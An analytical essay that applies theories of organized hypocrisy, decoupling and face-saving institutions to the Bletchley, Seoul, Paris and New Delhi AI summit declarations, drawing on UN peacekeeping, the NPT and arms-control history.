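# Organized hypocrisy, ritual cooperation and the AI summit declarations

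## The AI summit declarations and the charge against them

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. At each summit, governments endorsed a joint declaration on how the world should develop and oversee AI. Many of those governments were also trying to lead in the technology, or at least not to fall behind. According to *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report from Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, while middle powers struggle to close a widening gap in capacity.

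Organisation theorists and scholars of international politics have several explanations for why states say one thing together and do another separately. Organized hypocrisy is the practice of meeting some conflicting demands with talk and others with action. A face-saving institution is a weak agreement that results when governments help build an institution in order to keep it from imposing burdensome obligations. Other scholars study ritual, a patterned and repeated symbolic performance that builds membership, authority or shared belief, regardless of what happens to the resulting text. Using these ideas to explain the summits assumes that governments acted differently from what they jointly declared, and whether they did depends on what they signed.

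### What a declaration commits a government to

Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at a given time, and for specialised systems with comparable capacity for harm. Because what counts as frontier AI changes as the technology advances, a promise that governments made about it in 2023 also covers systems that nobody had yet built.

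A declaration is a joint political statement by governments. Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that consent to it, a declaration creates no legal obligation, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. Lawyers call such instruments soft law. To "sign" one often means only to let the country's name appear on a list. The Bletchley text lists countries "represented", and the New Delhi text lists countries "endorsing". Many companies and campaigners attend the summits, but Natorski argued in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that states still decide the agenda, the content of the text and how it is carried out.

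In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Raluca Csernatoni (2024) described the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty on the subject, but found that it lacked sufficient obligations and a robust system for reporting compliance. A binding treaty therefore does not necessarily demand much of the states that join it.

A text without legal force can still have value. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi divided soft law into an iterative kind, which prepares the way for binding rules, and a substitutive kind, which takes their place. He counts the decades of non-binding frameworks that led to European data protection law as iterative. He proposed four signs for telling the two kinds apart while a text is still in draft: a sunset clause or review mechanism, a timetable towards a binding instrument, duties for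 identifiable actors, and monitoring or reporting. Using these signs, he classed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts and the Seoul ministers' statement as substitutive. The test is sensible for its purpose, but it measures progress towards law, and a government can keep a promise that never becomes law. For example, the Bletchley signatories wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and most of them did.

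### The five documents

The four summits produced five joint texts, because at Seoul the leaders and the ministers issued separate ones.

| Document | Date | Signatories | US, UK and China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | All three | Safety risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US and UK, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals; cooperation on safety science |
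| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK, without China | The same goals, with more detail on severe risks |
| Paris Statement | Summit of 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, on a list from 2025 | China, without the US and UK | Access to AI, the public interest, work and energy |
| New Delhi Declaration | Summit of 18–19 February 2026; text released on 21 February | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026; 91 on 24 February | All three | Spreading the benefits of AI, especially for development |

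The Bletchley Declaration is the summit declaration most concerned with danger. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national safety policies, which might differ. The UK government, which hosted the summit, called the declaration a landmark agreement in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

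Six months later, the leaders at Seoul put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their text and its annex, the Statement of Intent, in which they announced a shared ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. The network was to be built on the AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. The ministers who met the next day were more specific, describing two capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous: giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Companies at Seoul made their own promises in a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

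China is on neither of the Seoul lists. The ministers' group otherwise closely resembled the one at Bletchley, though Brazil and Ireland also dropped out and Mexico and New Zealand joined. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that China did not rule out taking part again. China signed the next text, at Paris.

By the Paris summit, the focus had moved away from safety. The signatories listed six priorities, among them narrowing the digital divide, avoiding market concentration, and making AI sustainable "for people and the planet". They gave safety one short paragraph, much of it praise for the two earlier summits. Computer Weekly recalled that critics had faulted those summits for leaving out too many countries and groups, and some observers welcomed the change. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green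 approved of the move away from Bletchley's emphasis on safety but regretted the rest of the outcome. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, saw Paris as a turning point away from global collaboration and towards nationalism.

Counts of the Paris signatories vary. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries and two regional bodies, but not the United States or the United Kingdom. Tasioulas and his co-authors, writing in the month of the summit, gave 57 states and bodies. *Paris AI Action Summit* (Santucci, 2025) gives 61 countries. The Canadian figure is the safest to use because its source names every signatory.

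The counts for New Delhi differ mostly because they were made on different dates. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The copy on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it presumably dates from the days between. It lists Russia, Iran, Israel, the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

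That breadth came with modest content. The New Delhi text has seven themes, or "chakras", including skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and access to computing resources. Under most of them, the signatories only "take note" of some voluntary platform or set of principles. It is the only one of the five texts to use the phrase "non-binding", though none of the five is legally binding. The word "frontier" appears in neither the New Delhi text nor the Paris Statement. The United States and China have both signed two of the summit texts, one in 2023 on the dangers of the most advanced models and one in 2026 on sharing the benefits of AI. Their agreement on the second text is poor evidence that they agree about those dangers.

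### The charge

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week in New Delhi big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. Much criticism of the summits begins from that kind of contrast and moves quickly to an accusation of bad faith. In its strongest form the accusation contains three claims:

1. The words and the conduct conflict. Governments jointly promised to cooperate on making AI safe, and separately acted against what they had promised.
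2. Signing spared governments a reputational cost. A government that refused would have lost standing, abroad or with its own public, and a signature avoided the loss at almost no price.
3. That saving made it easier to compete. Because the declarations seemed to answer the demand for restraint, governments could pursue the lead in AI harder, or against less opposition, than they could have done otherwise.

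Different critics have supplied different parts of the charge. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, says most plainly that words and conduct conflict: "words and actions are running in opposite directions." The essay contrasts the spread of principles and guidelines with the ever faster release of powerful systems and the shrinking of safety teams. But most of that conduct was the companies', and the essay does not discuss the summits. It also attributes the conflict to causes that have little to do with hypocrisy: power over AI had passed into private hands, most states feared that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and global institutions were bad at problems that require collective action.

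After the Seoul summit, Csernatoni coined the phrase "AI summit pageantry" for gatherings that produce symbolic declarations while states and companies compete to set the rules. Her main complaint was that nobody could enforce the results. That complaint is fair, but it differs from the charge of hypocrisy, because a government may keep a promise that no one can enforce. To show a conflict between words and actions, a critic has to identify a specific commitment and a later act by a signatory that is incompatible with it. Competition alone is not enough, because the Bletchley signatories praised the opportunities of AI and called for innovation-friendly regulation in the same document in which they warned of catastrophe. A signatory that subsidises its AI industry has therefore not obviously broken its word.

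The declarations also arguably led to some action. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credited the first two summits with spurring governments and companies to act, and counted new safety institutes in Britain and the United States and an international scientific report on advanced AI among their achievements. The memo was not independent of the summits, since organisers of the earlier ones took part in the workshop behind it, and one co-author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the scientific report that it lists as a success. It also predates the Paris summit. Still, setting up a staffed institute is action, and anyone who argues that the declarations were only talk has to account for it. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argued that each summit had made progress, but too little for the pace of the technology.

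The idea that a signature protects a government's standing comes from Floridi, who wrote that "participation is free and refusal is reputationally risky." He was writing about "regulated actors", with the digital industry as his main example, but he argued that the same mechanism works between governments. He reasoned from incentives and gave no case in which a government suffered for refusing. The useful evidence is how allies, voters and the press treated governments that did not sign, such as China at Seoul and the United States and Britain at Paris, and what officials expected to happen before they decided. Comparing a declaration with a government's budget or laws cannot test the idea, because reputation depends on what others think of the government. Officials' expectations matter separately from what happened afterward, because a government may sign for fear of a penalty that would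 never have come.

Floridi's larger argument makes this part of the charge harder to sustain over time. He holds that repeated declarations without consequences lose credibility, as a currency loses value when the central bank prints too much of it. If so, a signature in 2026 should have won less good opinion than one in 2023. He answers that people who follow the subject closely grow sceptical, while the general public sees officials at work and assumes that someone is in charge. If he is right, the protection would survive mainly with the public, and a study of expert opinion would miss it.

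The claim that signing made competition easier is the most serious and the least documented. Floridi made a similar argument about what he called the governance illusion, in which campaigners spend scarce time on panels and drafts, politicians report progress, and anyone who asks for binding rules is told that governance is already under way. The AI Now Institute, a critical research group, likewise warned in *Reframing Impact*, its essay on the New Delhi summit, that voluntary schemes can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. Both arguments concern how declarations may weaken political pressure. Showing that they did would require evidence that pressure fell after a summit, or that officials used a declaration to deflect a demand for rules, and some reason to think that the same governments would have shown more restraint without the declaration. A government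 that refused to sign and competed just as hard would count against the claim.

The closest precedent Floridi offers is Oona Hathaway's 2002 study of human rights treaties, which found that ratification was sometimes associated with worse human rights outcomes. He calls the finding contested, and it concerns binding treaties rather than declarations. The correlation also does not show whether ratifying relieved pressure on governments or whether governments already inclined to abuse had more reason to ratify.

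Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If a declaration is so vague that no conduct could contradict it, the charge of conflict fails, but signing might still have protected a government from blame. If a government broke a clear promise but its public had never heard of the summit, the conflict would be real but there would be no reputational benefit. A government might also gain in reputation and compete exactly as hard as it would have anyway. Only the claim about easier competition depends on another, since there must be a reputational benefit before it can have an effect. A critic who proves that governments signed one thing and did another has therefore proved the smallest part of the accusation, and must still show that signing helped their reputations and that this made competition easier.

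Few scholars have explicitly applied the established theories of such gaps to the summits. Floridi's is the closest published argument, but he does not cite Nils Brunsson, who developed the theory of organized hypocrisy, Stephen Krasner, who applied the phrase to state sovereignty, or John Meyer and Brian Rowan, the sociologists behind the idea of decoupling, a gap between formal policy and practice. Csernatoni wrote of pageantry and spectacle without drawing on a theory of ritual. Companies have been studied more closely. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) used the concept of decoupling to study responsible-AI work inside technology firms, through 25 interviews with the people who do it and observation of industry workshops and training. There is no comparable study of governments at the AI summits, so what Brunsson, Krasner or Meyer and Rowan would make of the declarations has to be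 inferred for now from theories they built on other cases.

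## Organized hypocrisy as a theory of talk, decisions and action

Meyer and Rowan were thinking of schools and hospitals, Brunsson studied Swedish local government, and Krasner wrote about the history of state sovereignty since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. They all tried to explain how people can keep up rules, plans and principles for decades without following them. They disagree about whether anyone intends the mismatch between words and actions, and whether the words affect the actions at all.

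### Formal structure and daily work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) attributes much of the growth of formal organisations, with their departments, job titles and written policies, to legitimacy. People share ideas of what a proper hospital, university or firm contains, and an organisation that matches those ideas attracts trust and money whether or not the required parts improve its work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate, for example, may win research grants and better students, even though it gets less teaching for each dollar it spends. Meyer and Rowan doubted the usual explanation, that formal structures spread because they coordinate work, since researchers kept finding organisations in which staff broke the rules, decisions had no effect and inspection was a formality, even as formal organisations multiplied.

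Conforming also causes problems, because general rules fit particular jobs badly and different groups expect incompatible things. An organisation loses support if it refuses to conform, discredits itself if it admits the mismatch, and concedes that its present arrangements are wrong if it promises reform. Meyer and Rowan described a way out called decoupling, in which the official structure stays in place while the work adapts to circumstances. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting figures on results. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates. The result is often symbolic compliance, in which an organisation has the visible forms of a norm without the conduct that the norm requires.

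Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraudulent. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing the job properly, and that assumption can bring out people's best efforts. Because inspection threatens the assumption, they predicted that organisations that depend on legitimacy would keep inspection to a minimum, often with the consent of the outsiders who could demand it. A summit text without monitoring fits that prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that governments could not agree on who should inspect whom. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions but did not test them. They also claimed only that separating the structure from the work lets both continue undisturbed, not that the structure pushes the work in the opposite direction.

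### Conflicting demands in a Swedish city

For Meyer and Rowan, the main conflict is between looking right and working well. Brunsson's 1986 article *Organizing for Inconsistencies* considers organisations whose supporters want incompatible things. A company can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a market where customers agree with one another, but a government cannot choose its citizens and has to answer all of them.

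Brunsson distinguished three outputs that an organisation can use to satisfy conflicting demands. Talk is what its members say and write for the outside world, and decisions are what they formally resolve. The third output is what they actually do, which Brunsson first called products and later called action. Contradictory actions are hard to carry out because each one takes coordinated effort. Contradictory talk and decisions are easy to produce, provided that nobody has to act on them all. An organisation can therefore talk to please one group, decide to please another and act to please a third.

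His best example is a city whose voters wanted many large investments but which could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school first, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians drew up a new list that put the school next to last and a project they had formally approved before the election last. A month later they passed a budget that left out both and included four others, two from the top of the new list and two from near the bottom. The following year the city built only one of the four, a new Town Hall. In less than a year, supporters of many other projects had received only a ranking, a campaign promise or a line in the budget.

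Brunsson's point was that an organisation can produce such a record even if all its members are consistent, though some of these politicians may have been liars. Each party speaks for its own voters, the budget is a compromise that matches nobody's speeches, and administrators build what they prefer and are able to build. He found that local governments kept conflict apart from action in four ways. They alternated between periods of quarrelling and periods of work; they fought over some issues and cooperated on others; they showed disagreement to the general electorate and unity to organised negotiating partners; and they left debate to one body and execution to another. In a municipality that he called Runtown and followed for eight years, some politicians voted for a measure in the executive and against it in the council. They thought the executive existed to get things done and the council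 to display disagreement.

Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) contrasts two ideal types. An action organisation, such as a factory, survives by making things efficiently, and hypocrisy harms it because its staff need to be able to take instructions literally. A political organisation, such as a parliament, survives by voicing conflicting demands, and hypocrisy helps it. Real organisations combine the two types. A national government, for example, has to represent both people who fear AI and people who want to profit from it, while also running laboratories, buying computers and writing laws.

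In the 1986 article, Brunsson also predicted whether decisions would come before or after action. When politicians badly want something done, he expected them to let administrators start the work and to approve it afterwards, since people rarely resist a decision that describes what they are already doing. When politicians care little about the action, or do not want it, he expected them to decide first and leave the rest to others. If he is right, a passage in a declaration is better evidence of action when it describes work under way than when it promises future work. The Seoul leaders' plan to link safety institutes partly describes work under way, since some of the institutes already existed.

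### Decoupling and counter-coupling

Brunsson went further than Meyer and Rowan in one sentence of that article: "Production in one direction is facilitated by a compensating ideology in another direction." He had noticed that socialist governments often found it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages, and that, after 44 years of socialist rule, a liberal government had carried out the most extensive socialisation of Swedish industry. He was right to qualify his explanation with a "maybe", because a government facing failing industries might have taken them over whatever ideology it professed. The idea nevertheless differs from decoupling, as two invented towns show.

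Talk is decoupled from action when what an organization says has no effect on what it does. For example, a town council might adopt a cycling strategy because all the neighbouring towns have one, then widen the same roads it would have widened anyway. In counter-coupling, talk makes a contrary action possible. Suppose a council wants to build a ring road but is three votes short because several councillors fear for the town's air. The mayor proposes a clean-air pledge with no budget. The doubters can now tell their voters that they won something, so three of them change sides and the road goes ahead.

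The term "counter-coupling" comes from the political scientist Michael Lipson. Lipson (2006), in *Dilemmas of Global Governance*, took up Brunsson's 2003 restatement, in which talk or decisions in one direction make matching action less likely, and action makes matching talk less likely. Under decoupling, by contrast, there is no causal link between talk or decisions and action. Lipson also connected counter-coupling to research on treaties that have the opposite of their intended effect. Some scholars read the human rights findings that Floridi cited as evidence of such an effect.

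Somebody who compared only the documents with the roads would see a green policy and more traffic in both towns. Contradictions between AI declarations and budgets are just as ambiguous. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about who objected, what the declaration gave them, and whether they then stopped objecting.

### Krasner's calculating rulers

Krasner also used the phrase "organized hypocrisy", but with a different meaning. He started from James March and Johan Olsen's distinction between two ways of choosing how to act. Under a logic of consequences, people choose the action they expect will best serve their goals. Under a logic of appropriateness, they do what the rules require of someone in their position. For example, a minister might keep a treaty because breaking it would reduce exports, which is the logic of consequences, or because that is what a responsible government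 does, which is the logic of appropriateness.

In *Sovereignty* (1999), Krasner defined organized hypocrisy as the presence of longstanding norms that rulers frequently violate. He applied the idea to the principle that outsiders should not exercise authority inside a state. Rulers affirm this principle but break it whenever enough is at stake, sometimes by force and sometimes by agreement. Western powers imposed rules on eastern European states about the treatment of minorities, and governments accept conditions on their economic policy in return for loans from the International Monetary Fund. Krasner (2001) writes in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* that every major peace treaty since 1648 has breached the principle in some way. Yet the principle survives because rulers still find it useful as a script.

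Krasner expected more of this between states than within them, for several reasons. International norms contradict one another, as human rights and non-intervention do. Rulers depend on constituents at home who may not share the norms that diplomats profess abroad. Strong states can coerce weak ones, and no higher authority can settle which rule prevails. In such a setting, he argued, rulers usually act on the consequences they expect rather than on what is appropriate under the norms.

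Krasner's rulers are individuals, or behave like individuals. They calculate, want to stay in power, and know that they are saying one thing and doing another, whereas in Brunsson's city the inconsistency can arise from people who never consult one another. Lipson (2002), in *Peacekeeping*, an early version of his argument, also pointed out that the logic of consequences can always prevail in Krasner's world, while Brunsson described organisations in which the two logics coexist and neither dominates.

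Neither Krasner's nor Brunsson's account alone supports accusing the summit governments of both bad faith and harmful talk. Krasner describes a leader who signs without intending to be bound, but Lipson classes this hypocrisy as decoupling, so the leader's words do not make the violation easier. Brunsson describes talk that makes contrary action easier, but in his account nobody need have intended that effect. A critic may combine the two accounts, as many do, but then needs separate evidence for the motive and for the effect.

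Krasner's version also fits the AI declarations less well than its popularity suggests. He explained how norms persist despite centuries of violation. The oldest summit declaration dates only from 2023, and it is not yet clear that the declaration created a norm.

### Peacekeeping and the uses of hypocrisy

Lipson applied the theory to the United Nations, which member states expect both to respect sovereignty and to protect people from their own governments. He defined organized hypocrisy as a persistent inconsistency between what an organisation says and what it does, arising in response to conflicting moral and material pressures. This definition excludes a government that breaks a promise because it ran out of money or made a mistake.

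On 17 May 1994, during the Rwandan genocide, the Security Council voted to enlarge a peacekeeping mission that it had earlier cut to almost nothing. Member states then declined to send the troops. Lipson drew on the political scientist Michael Barnett, who argued that the Council had passed over a smaller, more feasible American plan because the larger one would make a better impression. In Bosnia, the Council declared Srebrenica and five other places safe areas. The commander on the ground estimated that deterring attacks would take 34,000 troops, but the Council authorised 7,600. Bosnian Serb forces later overran Srebrenica. Lipson thought it unlikely that the Council had simply miscalculated by trusting the presence of peacekeepers to deter attackers, because it had the commander's estimate and Serb forces had already defied UN troops escorting aid convoys.

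Lipson concluded that in both cases the resolutions deflected pressure to act, and so were closer to counter-coupling than to decoupling. The argument is stronger for Rwanda, where a feasible alternative had been proposed and, if Barnett is right, the grand resolution displaced it. For Bosnia, Lipson cited the journalist David Rieff, who reported that observers at the UN believed Britain and France needed to be seen doing something because they were under pressure at home to intervene. This is evidence of a motive, but it does not establish that either government would have intervened if the Council had never declared the safe areas.

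Lipson thought hypocrisy was not always harmful. Traditional peacekeeping rests on three principles: the warring parties consent, the peacekeepers are impartial, and they use force only in self-defence. In the Congo in March 2005, after militiamen killed nine Bangladeshi peacekeepers, UN troops with armoured vehicles and an attack helicopter launched an offensive that killed as many as 60 fighters. In Haiti that July, 1,400 UN troops attacked a gang in a Port-au-Prince slum. Both operations reportedly caused civilian casualties. That year, many delegations to the General Assembly's peacekeeping committee reaffirmed the three principles. In Lipson's view, the reaffirmation satisfied governments attached to the old rules and so left commanders free to break those rules to protect civilians.

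Lipson made a similar case for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. All five went on planning to keep their arsenals indefinitely. But Lipson argued that without the promise, developing countries would have found it politically hard to join, and the members might not have extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He worried about the United States' refusal to acknowledge earlier disarmament commitments at the 2005 review conference, because dropping the pretence might endanger a treaty that had helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

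The nuclear case shows how hard it can be to measure words against conduct. Stephen Rademaker, an American official, maintained that the United States was in full compliance with the treaty, pointing to cuts in its arsenal and a halt to testing. Lipson replied that Rademaker was reading "disarmament" as reduction rather than abolition, but conceded that the United States might be within the letter of the treaty. A declaration on "safe" AI leaves even more room for interpretation than a binding treaty on warheads, which can be counted.

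Whether hypocrisy does good depends on which actions it provides cover for. In the Congo, talk of restraint provided cover for using force to protect civilians. The theory doesn't require the talk to be more virtuous than the action. A government would also be practicing organized hypocrisy if it praised innovation at a summit to calm its technology companies while its officials quietly tested the companies' models.

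### Condemning private force and hiring it

More recently, Bures and Cusumano (2021), in *The Anti-Mercenary Norm and United Nations' Use of Private Military and Security Companies*, measured the gap between the UN's talk and action by comparing what its working group on mercenaries wrote about private security firms with what UN bodies spent on security. They measured talk by counting hostile terms, in context, across the group's reports since 2008, which total more than 418,000 words. "Impunity" appeared 29 times in connection with private contractors and "risk" 49 times. They measured action with procurement statistics, which show that spending on security services and equipment across the UN system rose by 486 per cent between 2009 and 2018. The UN's decision, a policy from its own security department, fell between the two by allowing armed contractors only as a last resort.

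The spending figures are rough, as Bures and Cusumano acknowledged, and include equipment and unspecified services as well as guards. One UN report put the number of armed private guards at more than 5,000 in late 2012, and another put it at 574 in May 2014, a difference probably due more to record-keeping than to policy. The size of the contradiction also depends on which standard the UN is held to. The working group conceded that security firms are not mercenaries, and the study treats any extensive use of them as a breach of the group's strict reading of the norm. Other parts of the UN may not have shared that reading.

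The growth in spending is too large for these problems to explain, so there was a gap between talk and action. But the evidence points to decoupling rather than counter-coupling. The people who condemned the firms and the people who hired them worked in different bodies, and the working group had little or no influence on the agencies. It also didn't shield the agencies from criticism. In 2014 it openly criticised their contracts and warned that hiring such firms could damage the UN's credibility. Evidence of counter-coupling would be a member state or a journalist who stopped asking about the contracts because the working group existed. Bures and Cusumano suggest that the group's survival reflected an attempt to show compliance with some members' expectations, which is plausible, but they did not trace what those members did afterwards.

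### Talk for the organisation's own staff

*No action without talk?* (von Billerbeck, 2020) argued that much of an organization's talk is for its own members, whereas all these accounts assume it is for outsiders. Von Billerbeck interviewed 37 current and former UN staff, most of them connected with the peacekeeping department, and asked how they lived with conflicting duties, such as delivering services quickly while letting local governments lead, or upholding human rights while bargaining with people who violate them.

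Von Billerbeck's interviewees coped by telling one another a simpler story. They appealed to the goodness of peace and of the UN Charter, to the legitimacy of speaking for the whole world, and to their own rare expertise. When results were poor, they redefined success as bearing witness, staying on, or preventing "the absolute worst happening". She called this self-legitimation, and found that it made staff more willing to take on risky work and deeply loyal to the organisation, a loyalty some expressed in openly religious terms. It also took time and discouraged them from asking whether the work was any good.

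Here the talk makes matching action more likely, which is the opposite of counter-coupling. If summit declarations work this way, a text that looks empty to a newspaper reader might still matter to an official in a safety institute, who can tell herself and her treasury that 28 governments endorsed the institute's work. The evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because interviews that record how staff describe themselves to a visiting scholar cannot show that they would have stopped working without the story. The scholar's questions would be worth putting to the officials who draft the AI declarations.

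### A state is not one organisation

A person who says one thing and does another is a hypocrite. A state is made up of ministries, agencies, courts and a legislature, so it seems odd to call it a hypocrite because its foreign ministry signed a declaration and its finance ministry paid for a data centre. Scholars at a conference raised a version of this objection with Lipson, asking whether the Secretary-General, the Security Council or the member states were supposed to be the UN's equivalent of Krasner's ruler.

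The objection has force against Krasner's version, but Brunsson's does not need a single actor and was developed by studying governments. In his account, the inconsistency arises because some people talk and others act. As a rule of thumb, Lipson proposed using Krasner's version where a small group decides and acts as a unit, as it may in national security, and Brunsson's where the organisation has many loosely connected parts. AI policy includes both cases. A handful of people around a president may decide on chip exports, while many people handle research funding.

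The reply leaves some difficulties when the theory is applied to the summits. The governments at a summit have no common budget or administration, so they do not together form an organisation of the kind Brunsson studied, and the theory has to apply to each signatory separately. A company's conduct counts as a government's action only where that government paid for it, permitted it or protected it. Loose connection also makes counter-coupling harder, because one ministry's talk can ease another ministry's action only if somebody outside sees both as the work of the same government and accepts the talk as compensation. Voters may do that, but a campaign group that follows a single bill through a legislature probably will not.

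### Can the theory explain any gap whatever?

If every contradiction between words and deeds confirms organized hypocrisy, the theory explains nothing. The political scientist Daniel Philpott raised this problem in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?* (2001), a review of Krasner's book. He accepted that rulers had breached sovereignty more often than scholars had recognised, but complained that Krasner collected the breaches and ignored the compliance. For three and a half centuries, states have mostly run their own courts, taxes and schools without outside interference. Counted across all states, subjects and years, cases of respect for sovereignty might far outnumber the violations. Krasner had anticipated the charge, answering that he had looked wherever violations were likely, including in all the major peace treaties, and had found them, but Philpott objected to choosing cases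 that way.

He also objected that by leaving out compliance, Krasner lost the chance to learn why rulers comply, and so could not show that norms have little effect. Another critic, Turan Kayaoglu, whom Lipson discusses, noted that Krasner's rulers are supposed to answer to constituents at home, yet his cases seldom show constituents pressing them. Both criticisms apply to the summits. A critic who lists a declaration's broken promises should also list the kept ones and name the people whose demands the government was trying to meet.

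Defenders of the theory can answer that it applies only under certain conditions. Lipson expected organized hypocrisy where an organisation faces inconsistent demands, where it exists largely to represent conflicting views, and where its performance is hard to measure. An organisation that answers to one authority and has a measurable task should therefore show little hypocrisy, and finding a lot would be evidence against the theory. But the conditions hold for nearly every government that has signed an AI declaration. They might explain why AI policy produces more hypocrisy than postal delivery, but they do not distinguish hypocritical signatories from sincere ones.

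### Evidence for and against

A sharper test is whether governments that promise more restraint show more of it. They should if governments carry out what they sign. Under decoupling, promises should not predict restraint. Under counter-coupling, governments that make stronger promises should show less restraint than they otherwise would have, and governments that act on safety should feel less need to talk about it. Simple comparisons between countries can mislead, because public alarm may push a government both to promise more and to do more, which would hide a compensating effect. It is more useful to compare governments under similar pressure, or one government before and after it signs.

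Three observations would favour counter-coupling in particular. Minutes or memoirs might show that officials chose a declaration because it would quiet critics of a policy they meant to pursue. Legislators might cite the summit as their reason for dropping a bill or voting for a subsidy they had opposed. The governments that speak most warmly about safety might be those about to put an unpopular acceleration of AI development before their parliaments. Krasner's version would require showing only that leaders privately expect to break the norm, break it when the stakes are high, and continue to affirm it afterwards.

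Other findings would count against the theory. If a government had funded its AI programme without serious opposition before anyone drafted the declaration, the declaration had no resistance to soften, and one could claim decoupling at most. If the shortfall disappears once a poor signatory gets money and trained staff, the cause was incapacity. If negotiators deliberately made the text weak so that it would require nothing of them, there may be no contradiction to explain. If campaigners use the text to force a change of policy, it has begun to constrain the government instead of protecting it.

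Governments may also change what they say to match what they do. Organized hypocrisy requires them to keep affirming a norm while acting against it. By the Paris summit in 2025, safety had become a minor theme. If governments were racing to build AI both then and at the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023, the Paris statement matched their conduct more closely than the Bletchley one did, leaving a smaller gap between talk and action for the theory to explain.

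## Weak agreements that save face

Brunsson and Krasner ask why people break existing promises and norms. They say less about why governments would spend years negotiating an agreement too weak to achieve its stated purpose. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla calls such agreements face-saving institutions and attributes them to deflective cooperation. Some governments want a strong agreement. Others do not, but are afraid to refuse openly, so they take part, appear constructive, and steer the talks towards an agreement that sounds good and requires little of them.

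### How deflective cooperation works

The pressure in Mantilla's theory comes mainly from other governments. Supporters of a new rule bring it before a body where every state has one vote, such as the UN General Assembly, and gather so much support that any opponent would be almost alone. Mantilla calls this social pressure. It works through shame, not sanctions or payments, and shame can affect even governments that have never accepted the principle behind the rule. Voters or legislators at home may add to the pressure.

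Mantilla argues that powerful states become vulnerable to standing alone when they compete with one another for moral leadership, which he calls social competition. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the allegiance of newly independent countries, so each had reason to fear looking less humane than the other. A powerful state without such a rival has less reason to hide its opposition.

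Mantilla uses the term "forum management" for the ways a government can influence talks that it can neither stop nor safely boycott. Sceptical governments may try to move the talks to a body they control, or to separate the subject they dislike from a larger negotiation so that different rules apply to it. They may agree to discuss the subject at length without deciding anything, or send it to expert meetings that poorer countries cannot staff. Some insist on consensus, which gives each of them a veto, or argue that the science is too uncertain to act on.

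All these moves can be sincere. A rule on weapons may well need the consent of the states that own them, and the science may really be uncertain. A move counts as deflection only if the government making it privately wants to prevent a strong agreement, so observers cannot identify deflection from the public debate alone.

When deflection succeeds, the sceptics relieve the pressure, keep their reputations and protect their interests, at least in the short term. They have to spend years on diplomatic work and make some real concessions. The supporters get less than they wanted but may accept the agreement as something to build on.

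### The convention of 1980

Mantilla developed the theory from the history of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty restricts the use of land mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons such as napalm, mainly to protect civilians, but it has no means of verification or enforcement. Most scholars think it failed to curb the use of these weapons. Mantilla read thousands of documents from 1968 to 1980 in the archives of Britain, the United States, France, Mexico and the International Committee of the Red Cross. He also interviewed negotiators, including Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the campaign for bans.

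The campaign began in 1968, when the United States was using napalm extensively in Vietnam. Neither superpower wanted to give up such weapons, but neither voted against the early UN resolutions. In 1971 Britain proposed a resolution on the laws of war that left out weapons, then withdrew it when a rival resolution that included them won overwhelming support. The following year the General Assembly adopted another Swedish-led resolution by 81 votes to 3, and the major Western powers were among the 22 states that abstained. British officials wrote privately that isolation would embarrass them and make them look insincere in later talks, and that public opinion at home was moving towards restrictions.

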